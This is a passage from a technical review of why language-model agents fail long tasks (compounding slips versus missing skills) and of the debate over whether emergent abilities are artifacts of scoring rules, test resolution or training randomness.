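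The system completed the puzzle without an error. The model's error rate on an individual answer was on the order of one in a thousand. If the rate were exactly one in a thousand, the system would have practically no chance of completing the puzzle with one attempt at each move. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes would raise that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to about 99.9%.

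The lead a system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. According to Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a model that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 17 to complete 90% of hundred-step tasks, and a lead of 40 for million-step tasks. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, no lead is large enough.

The experiment met several conditions that ordinary agent tasks often do not. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. They could divide the work into tiny steps, each with a known format and one correct answer, and count votes by exact match. When a step contains many decisions, two correct answers may not match, and the expected cost rises exponentially with step size. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle and that they do not know how many important problems can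 be divided this finely.

Voting also depends on errors differing from one attempt to the next. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially when the researchers counted very long or badly formatted answers. The system discarded such answers, which removed some of the shared errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, although it looked no harder than the others.

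For voting to work, the correct answer must also be the most likely one at every step. High average accuracy is not enough, because on a step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Arbuzov and colleagues draw a similar distinction between slips, which vary from sample to sample, and gaps in knowledge, which produce the same error every time. They know of no way to tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce.

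## Missing skills and accumulated slips

An agent may fail long tasks because it lacks one necessary skill, so its reliability on one step is close to zero regardless of the task's length. Suppose a flight-booking agent searches, compares fares and fills in passenger details almost without error, but cannot write a payment request in the format the airline's system accepts. It will fail every booking at that step. A missing skill is the main alternative to compounding errors as an explanation of a competence floor.

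Albayaydh and colleagues summarise a classification of tool-call errors into seven types, including invented function names, wrong argument names, values of the wrong type and invalid formatting. An agent that always gets the format wrong cannot act, however well it plans.

### Two agents with the same score

An agent that does nineteen steps of a twenty-step task with 99.9% reliability each, and the remaining step with 2% reliability, would complete the task about 2% of the time. So would an agent that does all twenty steps with 82.2% reliability each (author's arithmetic). But the two agents would respond differently to almost any change.

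| Change | Agent missing one skill | Agent prone to slips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Ten steps instead of twenty, hard step included | 2% | 14% |
| Ten steps instead of twenty, hard step left out | 99% | 14% |
| Someone does one step for the agent (the hard one, if there is one) | 98% | 2.4% |
| Up to three attempts at each step, with a perfect checker | 6% | 89% |
| A better model makes half as many errors on steps it could already do | 2% | 16% |

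A generally more careful model barely helps the agent with the missing skill. The agent's success rate jumps to about 98% once a new model has that skill.

Repeating the whole task only sometimes distinguishes the two agents, because 2% reliability on the hard step can arise in two ways. If the agent guesses the right payment format in one attempt out of fifty, a hundred attempts at a booking will include at least one success 87% of the time, the same as for the slip-prone agent. If it knows the right format for only one airline in fifty, it will succeed almost every time with that airline and never with the others, so it will still complete only 2% of bookings after a hundred attempts at each.

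### Success against task length

When every task has one step that requires the missing skill, success on n steps is s × pⁿ⁻¹, where s is the agent's reliability on that step and p is its reliability on each other step. Because s is low, success is low even on the shortest tasks, whereas under plain compounding with a high p it starts near 100% and falls as n grows.

Mittal's tool-use task, in which a model follows a hidden chain of links, contains examples of both patterns. These are the success rates for five of the nine models:

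| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |

All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. Even with so few runs, an accumulation of small slips can hardly explain why the smallest model never succeeded at two steps. Fifteen failures in a row would be unlikely if its true success rate were above 18%, which corresponds to a per-step reliability of 43% (author's arithmetic).

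The table does not show what the smallest model lacked, but it may plausibly have been the ability to format tool calls. Across the whole study, 21% of runs contained a reply that the program could not read as a valid action. Mittal left out three other small models because they did not follow the required response format, so the study probably understates how often small models lack this skill. Format errors can also be occasional slips by a capable model. Mittal found more format errors in longer runs, as one would expect from such slips. A model that breaks the format on 1% of turns will do so at least once in 15% of sixteen-turn runs (author's arithmetic).

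Qwen2.5-72B could clearly make the tool calls, since every link in the chain needs the same kind of call and the model followed four links without a failure. Its score fell more steeply between eight and sixteen steps than it would with constant per-step reliability, so it may have lacked a skill that only long chains require, such as keeping its place in a long record. Neither a missing skill nor accumulated slips explains Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's results well. A per-step reliability of 45% would account for its score at two steps but predicts 4% at four, where it scored 53%. The samples are small, so chance may explain part of the difference.

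Missing skills can also produce exactly the curve that compounding predicts, because longer tasks give the agent more chances to need a skill it lacks. If each step has a 17.8% chance of requiring something the agent can't do, the agent succeeds on 0.822ⁿ of n-step tasks, just as it would if it slipped at random on 17.8% of steps.

Measuring length by the number of steps an agent took also confounds length with difficulty, because agents tend to take more steps on harder tasks. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work by Mehtiyev and Assunção in which the link between long runs and failure largely reversed once they controlled for difficulty.

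### Repeated runs of one task

Running the same task several times helps distinguish missing skills from accumulated slips in a way that task length does not. An agent that can't do a necessary step will fail every run, whereas random slips will cause only some runs to fail.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran two Qwen models eight times on each of 150 software bugs. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed three runs by each of 22 models on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks involve applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. The table sorts the tasks by outcome (this report's calculations from the papers' figures).

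| Agent | Runs per task | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OSWorld | 10 | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, software bugs | 8 | 43% | 47% | 9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, software bugs | 8 | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Toolathlon | 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, Toolathlon | 3 | 43% | 27% | 31% |

Tasks clearly differ in difficulty. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 68% of all its runs. If it had a 68% chance on every task, it would have solved only 5% of tasks in all eight runs and failed almost none in all eight.

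*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this kind of difference with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. The paper uses it to judge how stable an evaluation is, but it also bears on missing skills. It is near zero if every task carries the same risk of random failure, and near one if each task always succeeds or always fails. The same idea, applied to pairs of a model and a task in Lee's counts, gives about 0.58 (author's arithmetic).

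A high value does not prove that skills are missing, because compounding errors can produce it too. An agent that averages six fatal errors per run on a very long task will almost certainly fail all eight attempts, even if it can do every step. Barring a lucky guess or a faulty test, a single success shows that the agent has every skill the task needs. A few failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks one, since an agent with a 5% chance of success fails three runs in a row 86% of the time and eight in a row 66% of the time.

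The mix of missing skills and slips changes with difficulty. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code scaffold on operations-research problems, with three runs per task. The agent solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once and 7 every time. Of 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and 1 every time. A larger share of the hard tasks went unsolved in all three runs, and the agent was less consistent on those it could solve.

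### Successful and failed runs compared

Lee examines what distinguishes a model's successful runs from its failures on the same task. Of 2,286 model-task pairs, 286 succeeded in all three runs, 1,485 failed in all three, and 515 had mixed results. Comparing runs within a mixed pair holds the model and task fixed.

For each task, Lee lists the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the list. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same pair, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.077. Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. But successful runs scored higher in only 60% of the mixed pairs.

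Lee assumes that the randomness in each run is unrelated to how the run would otherwise turn out, and so treats departure from the usual tools as a cause of failure. The assumption is plausible for the random choice of tokens, but tool choices also depend on what has already happened. An agent that has misread a file may try unusual tools because it is already failing, in which case the failure causes the departure. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved feature of a run could cause both, and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back to the usual tools. Until someone runs that experiment, Lee's projection that restarting the runs that stray most would raise their success rate by 8.8 points remains an estimate.

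Lee's evidence that capable agents fail at random is stronger than the evidence about why they do, but it covers only the mixed pairs, which account for about 15% of all failed runs. The other 85% come from pairs that never succeeded (author's arithmetic). Lee treats those pairs as cases of missing capability, but three runs are too few to distinguish an agent that cannot succeed from one that rarely does.

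### Supplying the missing piece

If an agent lacks one skill or fact, supplying it should raise success sharply, while extra time or attempts should help little. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, came close to testing this. Their agents had to find and run published scientific models, for example to estimate the distances of galaxies from images. The researchers gave the agent either the task alone or increasing amounts of help: the name of the right model, then instructions for loading it, and finally a full recipe.

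The information affected scores more than the time limit (5 to 20 minutes) or the size of the underlying Qwen3.5 model (35 to 397 billion parameters). Extra time helped mainly when the agent already had enough information or a capable enough model. Either missing knowledge or accumulated slips could explain these results, because a full recipe supplies knowledge and also removes many decisions. In the earlier example, removing ten of the twenty steps raises the agent's success rate from 2% to 14%. Chance also mattered, since about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

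Agents sometimes fail because the instructions leave something out, not because they lack a skill. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's tasks to state what the grading program required, GPT-5's average success rate rose from 58% to 68%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 improved less.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared two kinds of retry, each with up to five further attempts. Kimi's success rate reached 62% when it was told only that it had failed, and 73% when a simulated user also explained what was wrong. Some failures that look like a lack of skill or bad luck therefore come from missing information about what the grader checks.

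Plans had less consistent effects. Three smaller agents each wrote a plan and reused it in every run, choosing tokens without randomness. The share of tasks solved three times out of three rose from 13% to 19% for OpenCUA but hardly changed for Qwen3-VL-8B. An agent's own plan can't supply knowledge the agent lacks. When the researchers instead drew plans from earlier runs whose outcomes they knew, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved every time rose from 58% to 65% over two rounds, while Claude did slightly worse.

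Sinha and colleagues isolated execution more cleanly by giving models both the plan and the knowledge needed to compute running sums. The models still made mistakes, so at least some execution failures occur even when models have both.

### Locating the first fatal error

A missing skill should make runs fail at the same kind of step every time, whereas slips should be scattered across different kinds of steps. A log of the first error in each run would in principle distinguish the two, but visible errors don't reliably show where a run went wrong.

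Shen and colleagues measured this without relying on anyone's judgement. They took 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B and 60 by Qwen3.5-9B, restored the computer to its state after different steps along each run, and let the agent continue at least eight times from each point. The share of continuations that succeeded gave the agent's chance of success at that point.

If every slip were fatal and nothing else affected the outcome, the chance of success would drop to zero at a single step. The researchers classed a failure as a cliff if one drop accounted for at least half of the total loss, and as erosion otherwise. Only 17 of the larger model's failures and 20 of the smaller model's were cliffs. In the rest, the chance of success fell over several steps, which fits neither a single missing skill nor a single fatal slip. Part of the decline, especially for the smaller model, came from the limit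 of 100 steps per run, because wasted steps left the agent with fewer to use.

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. For the larger model, they tested 95 of the marked steps. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 64 of them, so a log of apparent mistakes would have been misleading.

For both models, the largest drop typically came a little over a quarter of the way through the run. With the larger model, it usually came when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis while reading code. Lee reports a different pattern on Toolathlon, where successful and failed runs used similar tools for the first half and diverged clearly only near the end. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually rather than take one wrong turn early. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that misunderstands a file uses the same tool as one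 that understands it. Lee's measure would register the misunderstanding only later, when the agent began to act on it.

These restarts cannot show how often skills are missing, because Shen and colleagues chose only tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight runs, which excludes any task it could not do at all. *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual agent benchmark, includes such tasks but logs failures more crudely. When the strongest models failed, they mostly gave wrong outputs. Weaker models produced more malformed actions and more often ran out of steps. Running out of steps accounted for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. It does not explain why a run failed, but the malformed actions suggest that some weak models had trouble operating the tools at all.

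### Both causes in one model family

A small model may fail because it lacks a skill, while larger models in the same family have the skill and fail mainly through slips. Suppose that the small, medium and large versions of a model complete one hard step 2%, 90% and 99.9% of the time, and every other step 95%, 98% and 99.9% of the time. They then succeed on 0.8%, 61% and 98% of twenty-step tasks. Most of the gain from small to medium comes from acquiring the skill, and most of the gain from medium to large comes from making fewer slips. On hundred-step tasks, the medium version succeeds only 12% of the time, even though it has the skill (author's arithmetic).

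A floor caused by a missing skill should therefore appear at the same model size for short and long tasks, as long as all of them need the skill. A floor caused by compounding should move to larger models as tasks get longer. The Llama models in Mittal's table show signs of both. Success on two-step tasks rises from 0% to 100% between 1 and 8 billion parameters, while success on eight-step tasks rises mainly between 8 and 70 billion, from 7% to 67%. The models come from different Llama releases, so they differ in more than size.

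The repeated runs of the Claude 4.5 models are also consistent with a mixture of missing skills and accumulated slips. From Haiku to Opus, the share of Toolathlon tasks that the model never solved fell by 18 percentage points, the share it always solved rose by 18 points, and the share it sometimes solved stayed at 27%. The larger model seems to have become able to solve some new tasks and to solve others reliably.

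A larger model can still lack a skill it needs. In *Hell or High Water* (2025), which tests how agents cope when tools fail, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters did worse than a smaller one because it tended to ignore instructions on how to format its replies. The problem disappeared at about 70 billion parameters. Training can also change an agent's abilities without changing the model's size. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), an analysis of 900 agent runs, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 outperformed V3, which has the same architecture, and attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning after the initial training.

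The scaffold can also make up for some gaps. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) sorts agent failures by the ability involved, such as tool use, knowledge or planning, and matches each kind to possible changes in the scaffold. A program that corrected malformed tool calls could remove a floor caused by formatting without changing the model, but it would do little for an agent whose errors were spread over twenty different kinds of step.

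## The argument that emergent abilities come from the scoring rule

A competence floor could also come from the way people score results. Researchers have debated this since 2022, mostly for language models that answer single questions without tools. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, because they score no better than chance and so show no trend.

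One example is a set of arithmetic problems that involve adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply with the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (elementary calculations). For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion parameters.

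The difficulty of prediction had practical effects. Even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

### From smooth loss to a sudden rise

Wei and colleagues considered whether scoring could explain these jumps. On six tasks, they found that small models' loss improved while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because a lack of partial credit could not account for jumps on classification tasks, and the trend in loss did not show at what model size the scores would rise.

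Schaeffer and colleagues developed the idea into a full argument in their 2023 paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?"

1. As models grow, their loss per token falls smoothly. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.
2. The probability of a correct token, p, therefore rises smoothly.
3. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly p to the power L.
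4. If the score is instead the token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, it is roughly L × (1 − p).

The table applies these formulas to five imaginary models, each with half the loss of the one before (author's arithmetic).

| Loss per token | Chance of a correct token | Accuracy on five-token answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
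| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The second model makes far fewer mistakes than the first, but its accuracy is still close to zero. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the ability appeared around the third model.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If the probability of the correct option on a two-option question rises gradually from 45% to 55%, the score jumps from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, changes only gradually.

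This partly answers the objection about classification tasks. But a benchmark score averages over many questions, so it rises suddenly only if many of them flip from wrong to right at about the same model size, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped at the largest model sizes, but token edit distance on the same answers improved steadily with size. When they generated more test problems and measured accuracy again, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

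"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" next tested BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Its premise was that if emergence were a property of the models and tasks, it should appear under any reasonable metric. Each combination of task, metric and model family received an emergence score, calculated as the total improvement divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% came from two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match.

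The 92% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most claimed cases of emergence will involve these metrics whether or not they cause the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other metrics showed no emergence. They also took tasks on which LaMDA seemed to show emergent abilities under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

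They add that with so many combinations of tasks, metrics and model families, some would look emergent by chance. They put the number at about a million, but their figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to about 88,000.

For the last test, they deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no reports of emergent abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly.

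The vision experiments show that a scoring rule can make a smoothly improving model appear to improve suddenly, but not how often this happened in the published cases. The arithmetic test is more direct evidence because it rescored the same answers on a task that others had cited as an example of emergence.

### Success rates too low to see

Small models can also appear to lack an ability because the test has too few problems, which Schaeffer and colleagues call a lack of resolution. A model that solves one problem in 10,000 will score zero on a 100-problem test 99% of the time. A model ten times as good will still score zero 90% of the time. It would take about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the weaker model succeed at least once (author's arithmetic). This problem is separate from the choice of metric, since enough attempts would reveal the improvement under the same metric.

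Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They objected to changing the metric because a smooth substitute does not explain why the score people care about rises suddenly. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Dividing successes by attempts gives an estimate of the model's success rate.

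Researchers trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that success rates followed the formula exp(−c/Nᵃ), where N is the number of parameters and c and a are constants fitted to the data. This is the compounding formula for a model whose loss falls as a power of its size. The researchers used the formula to predict how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would do.

| Task | Predicted success | Actual success |
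|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first training mixture | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second mixture | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (guessing films from emoji) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper highlights the first result, on HumanEval, which had a relative error of only 0.05%. The Emoji Movie prediction was 19% too high. The HumanEval prediction came from a separate curve for each problem, and it also used the model's loss on the correct answers where successes were too rare. A single curve for the whole test predicted 6.55%. The target model was also only 1.6 times as large as the largest model in the fit, and no success rate reached 7%. The predictions show that scores that appear to be zero can contain a usable trend, but they do not test whether the trend continues through the steep part of the curve.

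Sampling repeatedly until the model passes is a poor method for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide small improvements. It is also expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one run of a frontier model on a UK government cybersecurity test at $3,000 to $5,000. If an agent succeeded once in 10,000 runs, its first success would cost at least $30 million on average (author's arithmetic).

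### What the formula leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors on different tokens are not independent and that the error rate varies across tokens. They use the formula because its results resemble the published jumps. The dependence between errors makes it hard to convert one metric into another. Suppose a model averages one wrong token per five-token answer. Accuracy is zero if every answer has exactly one wrong token, 33% if the errors are independent, and 80% if a fifth of the answers are entirely wrong and the rest are perfect (author's arithmetic). A steady trend in edit distance therefore does not determine how accuracy will change.

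The formula also does not easily explain why the jump is sharp. A longer answer only shifts the accuracy curve along a logarithmic axis of model size, without making it steeper. The share of correct tokens follows the same curve at smaller sizes, and edit distance is approximately that curve turned upside down. Accuracy jumps while edit distance improves steadily mainly because the tested models fall on different parts of the same curve.

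The steepness of the curve depends on how fast the loss falls. The two largest GPT-3 models in the arithmetic test differ 26-fold in size. For accuracy to rise from 10% to 90% between them, loss per token would have to fall almost in inverse proportion to size (author's arithmetic). All-or-nothing scoring can hide early progress, but a rise that steep also requires the loss on arithmetic to fall very fast. The argument starts from the fall in loss and does not explain its speed.

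Gaps in size between the tested models can add to the impression of a jump. With no model tested between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a chart cannot show whether accuracy rose gradually or all at once. Schaeffer and colleagues list too few large models as a third source of apparent emergence, alongside the metric and the number of test problems.

Hu and colleagues found a different problem with the compounding explanation. On five of eight tasks in which models had to follow unusual patterns shown in a few examples, success grew faster with model size than the formula allows. They proved that multi-step reasoning has the opposite effect in their model, although some researchers had suggested that it causes such acceleration. If each step follows the formula but some steps improve faster than others, the slowest-improving step eventually limits progress, and success on the whole task grows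 more slowly than the formula predicts.

They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task, and that progress speeds up when a faster-improving circuit takes over. A curve based on this idea fitted their results better, though they call their test of the explanation superficial.

### Prediction before and after the fact

Schaeffer and colleagues describe emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable. A smooth metric can show that an ability developed gradually, but people who find the smooth curve afterwards already know which task and metric to examine. To predict accuracy, they would need to know how the smooth metric will change in larger models and how to convert it into accuracy.

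Conversion was difficult even on multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve such benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score tracked its training compute at each stage of the calculation that turns token probabilities into accuracy.

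On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The probability of the correct answer relative to the other options had a correlation that high for only 40% of questions. Converting to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

Accuracy becomes less predictable because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It chooses correctly if it divides the other 60% equally among the wrong options, but wrongly if it gives all 60% to one of them. A trend in the probability of the correct answer does not distinguish these cases, and the differences do not cancel out across questions. To predict accuracy, one would have to predict how the probability of each wrong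 option changes with scale on each question.

The Brier score did not help much, because it also depends on the wrong options. The mirage paper had used it to make jumps disappear from LaMDA's results. The 2024 study, which has the same lead researcher, found that it doesn't restore the lost connection with compute, so scores on a metric that removes apparent jumps can still be hard to forecast.

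A continuous metric can even rank weak models incorrectly. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied seven models that solved less than 1% of problems from a mathematics competition, and seven that solved 1.7–3.0% of a set from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. They ranked each group by loss on correct solutions and compared that ranking with the true order by success rate. Agreement was 0.33 on the mathematics problems and −0.05 on the exam questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

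### The claim in 2026

The experiments behind the mirage argument used models that are now far out of date, and Schaeffer and colleagues softened the argument before publication. In their May 2023 preprint, they described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published later that year, they wrote that it might be responsible for some claimed cases, and that other abilities might really appear abruptly. In both versions, they said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

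*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes many reported jumps in ability partly to the metric or to a mixture of tasks, and treats others as real transitions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, also concludes that metrics explain some cases but not all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that some jumps remain under continuous metrics, including the probability of the correct token.

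Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability that improves smoothly under a finer metric should still count as emergent. Under the definition of Wei and colleagues, the answer depends on when an ability counts as absent. A model that adds two numbers correctly once in 10,000 attempts has the ability in one sense, but is too unreliable to use as a calculator.

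According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers can now forecast some scores fairly well but still disagree about how unpredictable new abilities are. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the past progress of publicly available models. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by about two percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. The network does not assume that every task follows the same kind of curve, since performance on some tasks stops improving or gets worse as models grow.

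Ordinary forecasts often leave out the cases that matter most for emergence, those in which small models score near zero. Krajewski and colleagues' curves predicted the results of larger training runs to within a few points, but they were fitted only to runs that scored at least five points above chance.

van Adrichem and colleagues tried to recover a trend from weaker models by giving them hints. They showed a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that had the solution influence its choice of tokens. With enough help, even weak models solved some problems. The researchers measured how accuracy depended on both model size and the amount of help, and used the relationship to predict how larger models would do with no help at all.

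They tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way with increasing amounts of compute, using grade-school math problems. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved at most about 2% of the problems, while the largest, trained with 10²³, solved 25.9%. An ordinary forecast from models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs was 12 points too low. A forecast made with a stronger model's help came within 3 points, even though it used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute.

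This jump in accuracy itself was therefore predictable from models that seemed unable to do the task. However, the method needs worked solutions, and this version also needs a stronger model that can use them. The average forecast error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when there was only one training run at most model sizes. The researchers also chose the general shape of their curve after examining results from models of all sizes, including the largest. A stricter test would be to publish a forecast before anyone trains the larger model.

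## Jumps that survive a change of scoring rule

If a scoring rule produces a jump, a more gradual score for the same ability should remove it, but some jumps remain. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that in 2022 Wei and colleagues found at least four tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which scores rose sharply even with partial credit. Later studies of such jumps suggest that a model sometimes learns a skill within a narrow range of scale, or fails to learn it at all.

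### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared test scores with pre-training loss (the average prediction error on the training text) rather than with model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On all twelve tests, models with the same loss had about the same score, regardless of size.

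Scores improved from the start on eight of the tests, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four are MMLU and C-Eval, which consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and in Chinese translation. Another 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

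Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that the models had not yet learned to answer the questions. They compare two imaginary models that ignore the question. One always gives option A a probability of 100% and scores 1.5. The other gives each of the four options 25% and scores 0.75, which is half the error, although it has learned nothing about any subject. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the real models got below that only after the loss reached the threshold.

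Token edit distance has a similar problem. In the survey's arithmetic example, a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. A smooth curve may therefore show progress in something other than the ability in question.

Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, which makes a bend in the curve rather than a step. A bend is hard to distinguish from a smooth curve that starts very slowly. By luck, accuracy can vary by about 2.3 percentage points either side of 25% on C-Eval's 1,346 questions and by about 0.7 on MMLU's 14,042 (author's arithmetic), so smaller improvements could easily go unnoticed.

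They also tried continuous metrics on only two tests, so all-or-nothing scoring might still explain the flat stretch on GSM8K. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer. Loss also does not always predict ability. The survey cites work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity, a measure based on loss, but very different abilities.

### Training runs that split into successes and failures

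Researchers usually train one model at each size, because large training runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size, varying only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

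At the smallest sizes, every model failed. At many larger sizes, the models split into one group that did well on the longer numbers and another that did badly. As size increased further, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose mostly gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

The same ability can therefore seem to develop gradually or suddenly, depending on what researchers plot. An average over many training runs rises fairly smoothly and hides the split between models that have the ability and models that lack it. Suppose the chance that a run produces the ability is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 64% chance of seeing a single clean jump, equally likely at the second size or the third, and a 20% chance of seeing a larger model lack the ability when a smaller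 one had it (author's arithmetic).

The split itself appeared abruptly, once models had at least three layers or two attention heads per layer (an attention head is a component that draws information from earlier tokens). On a similar counting task, one-layer models never handled longer sequences, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues interpret the start of the split as the minimum capacity for learning the task. This minimum is real, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a jump in a published chart may greatly overstate how large a model has to be.

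### Scoring by the worst token

Exact-match accuracy could have caused the split, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score. They calculated the loss on each token of an answer, assuming the earlier tokens were correct, and kept only the largest. They then averaged these maximum losses over all test answers. The runs still formed separate groups on this score.

This score has no cutoff. If the loss on every token halves, the score halves too. It can also show progress that accuracy misses. A model that raises the probability of its worst digit from one in a million to one in a thousand still almost always gets the sum wrong, but its score on that answer halves (author's arithmetic).

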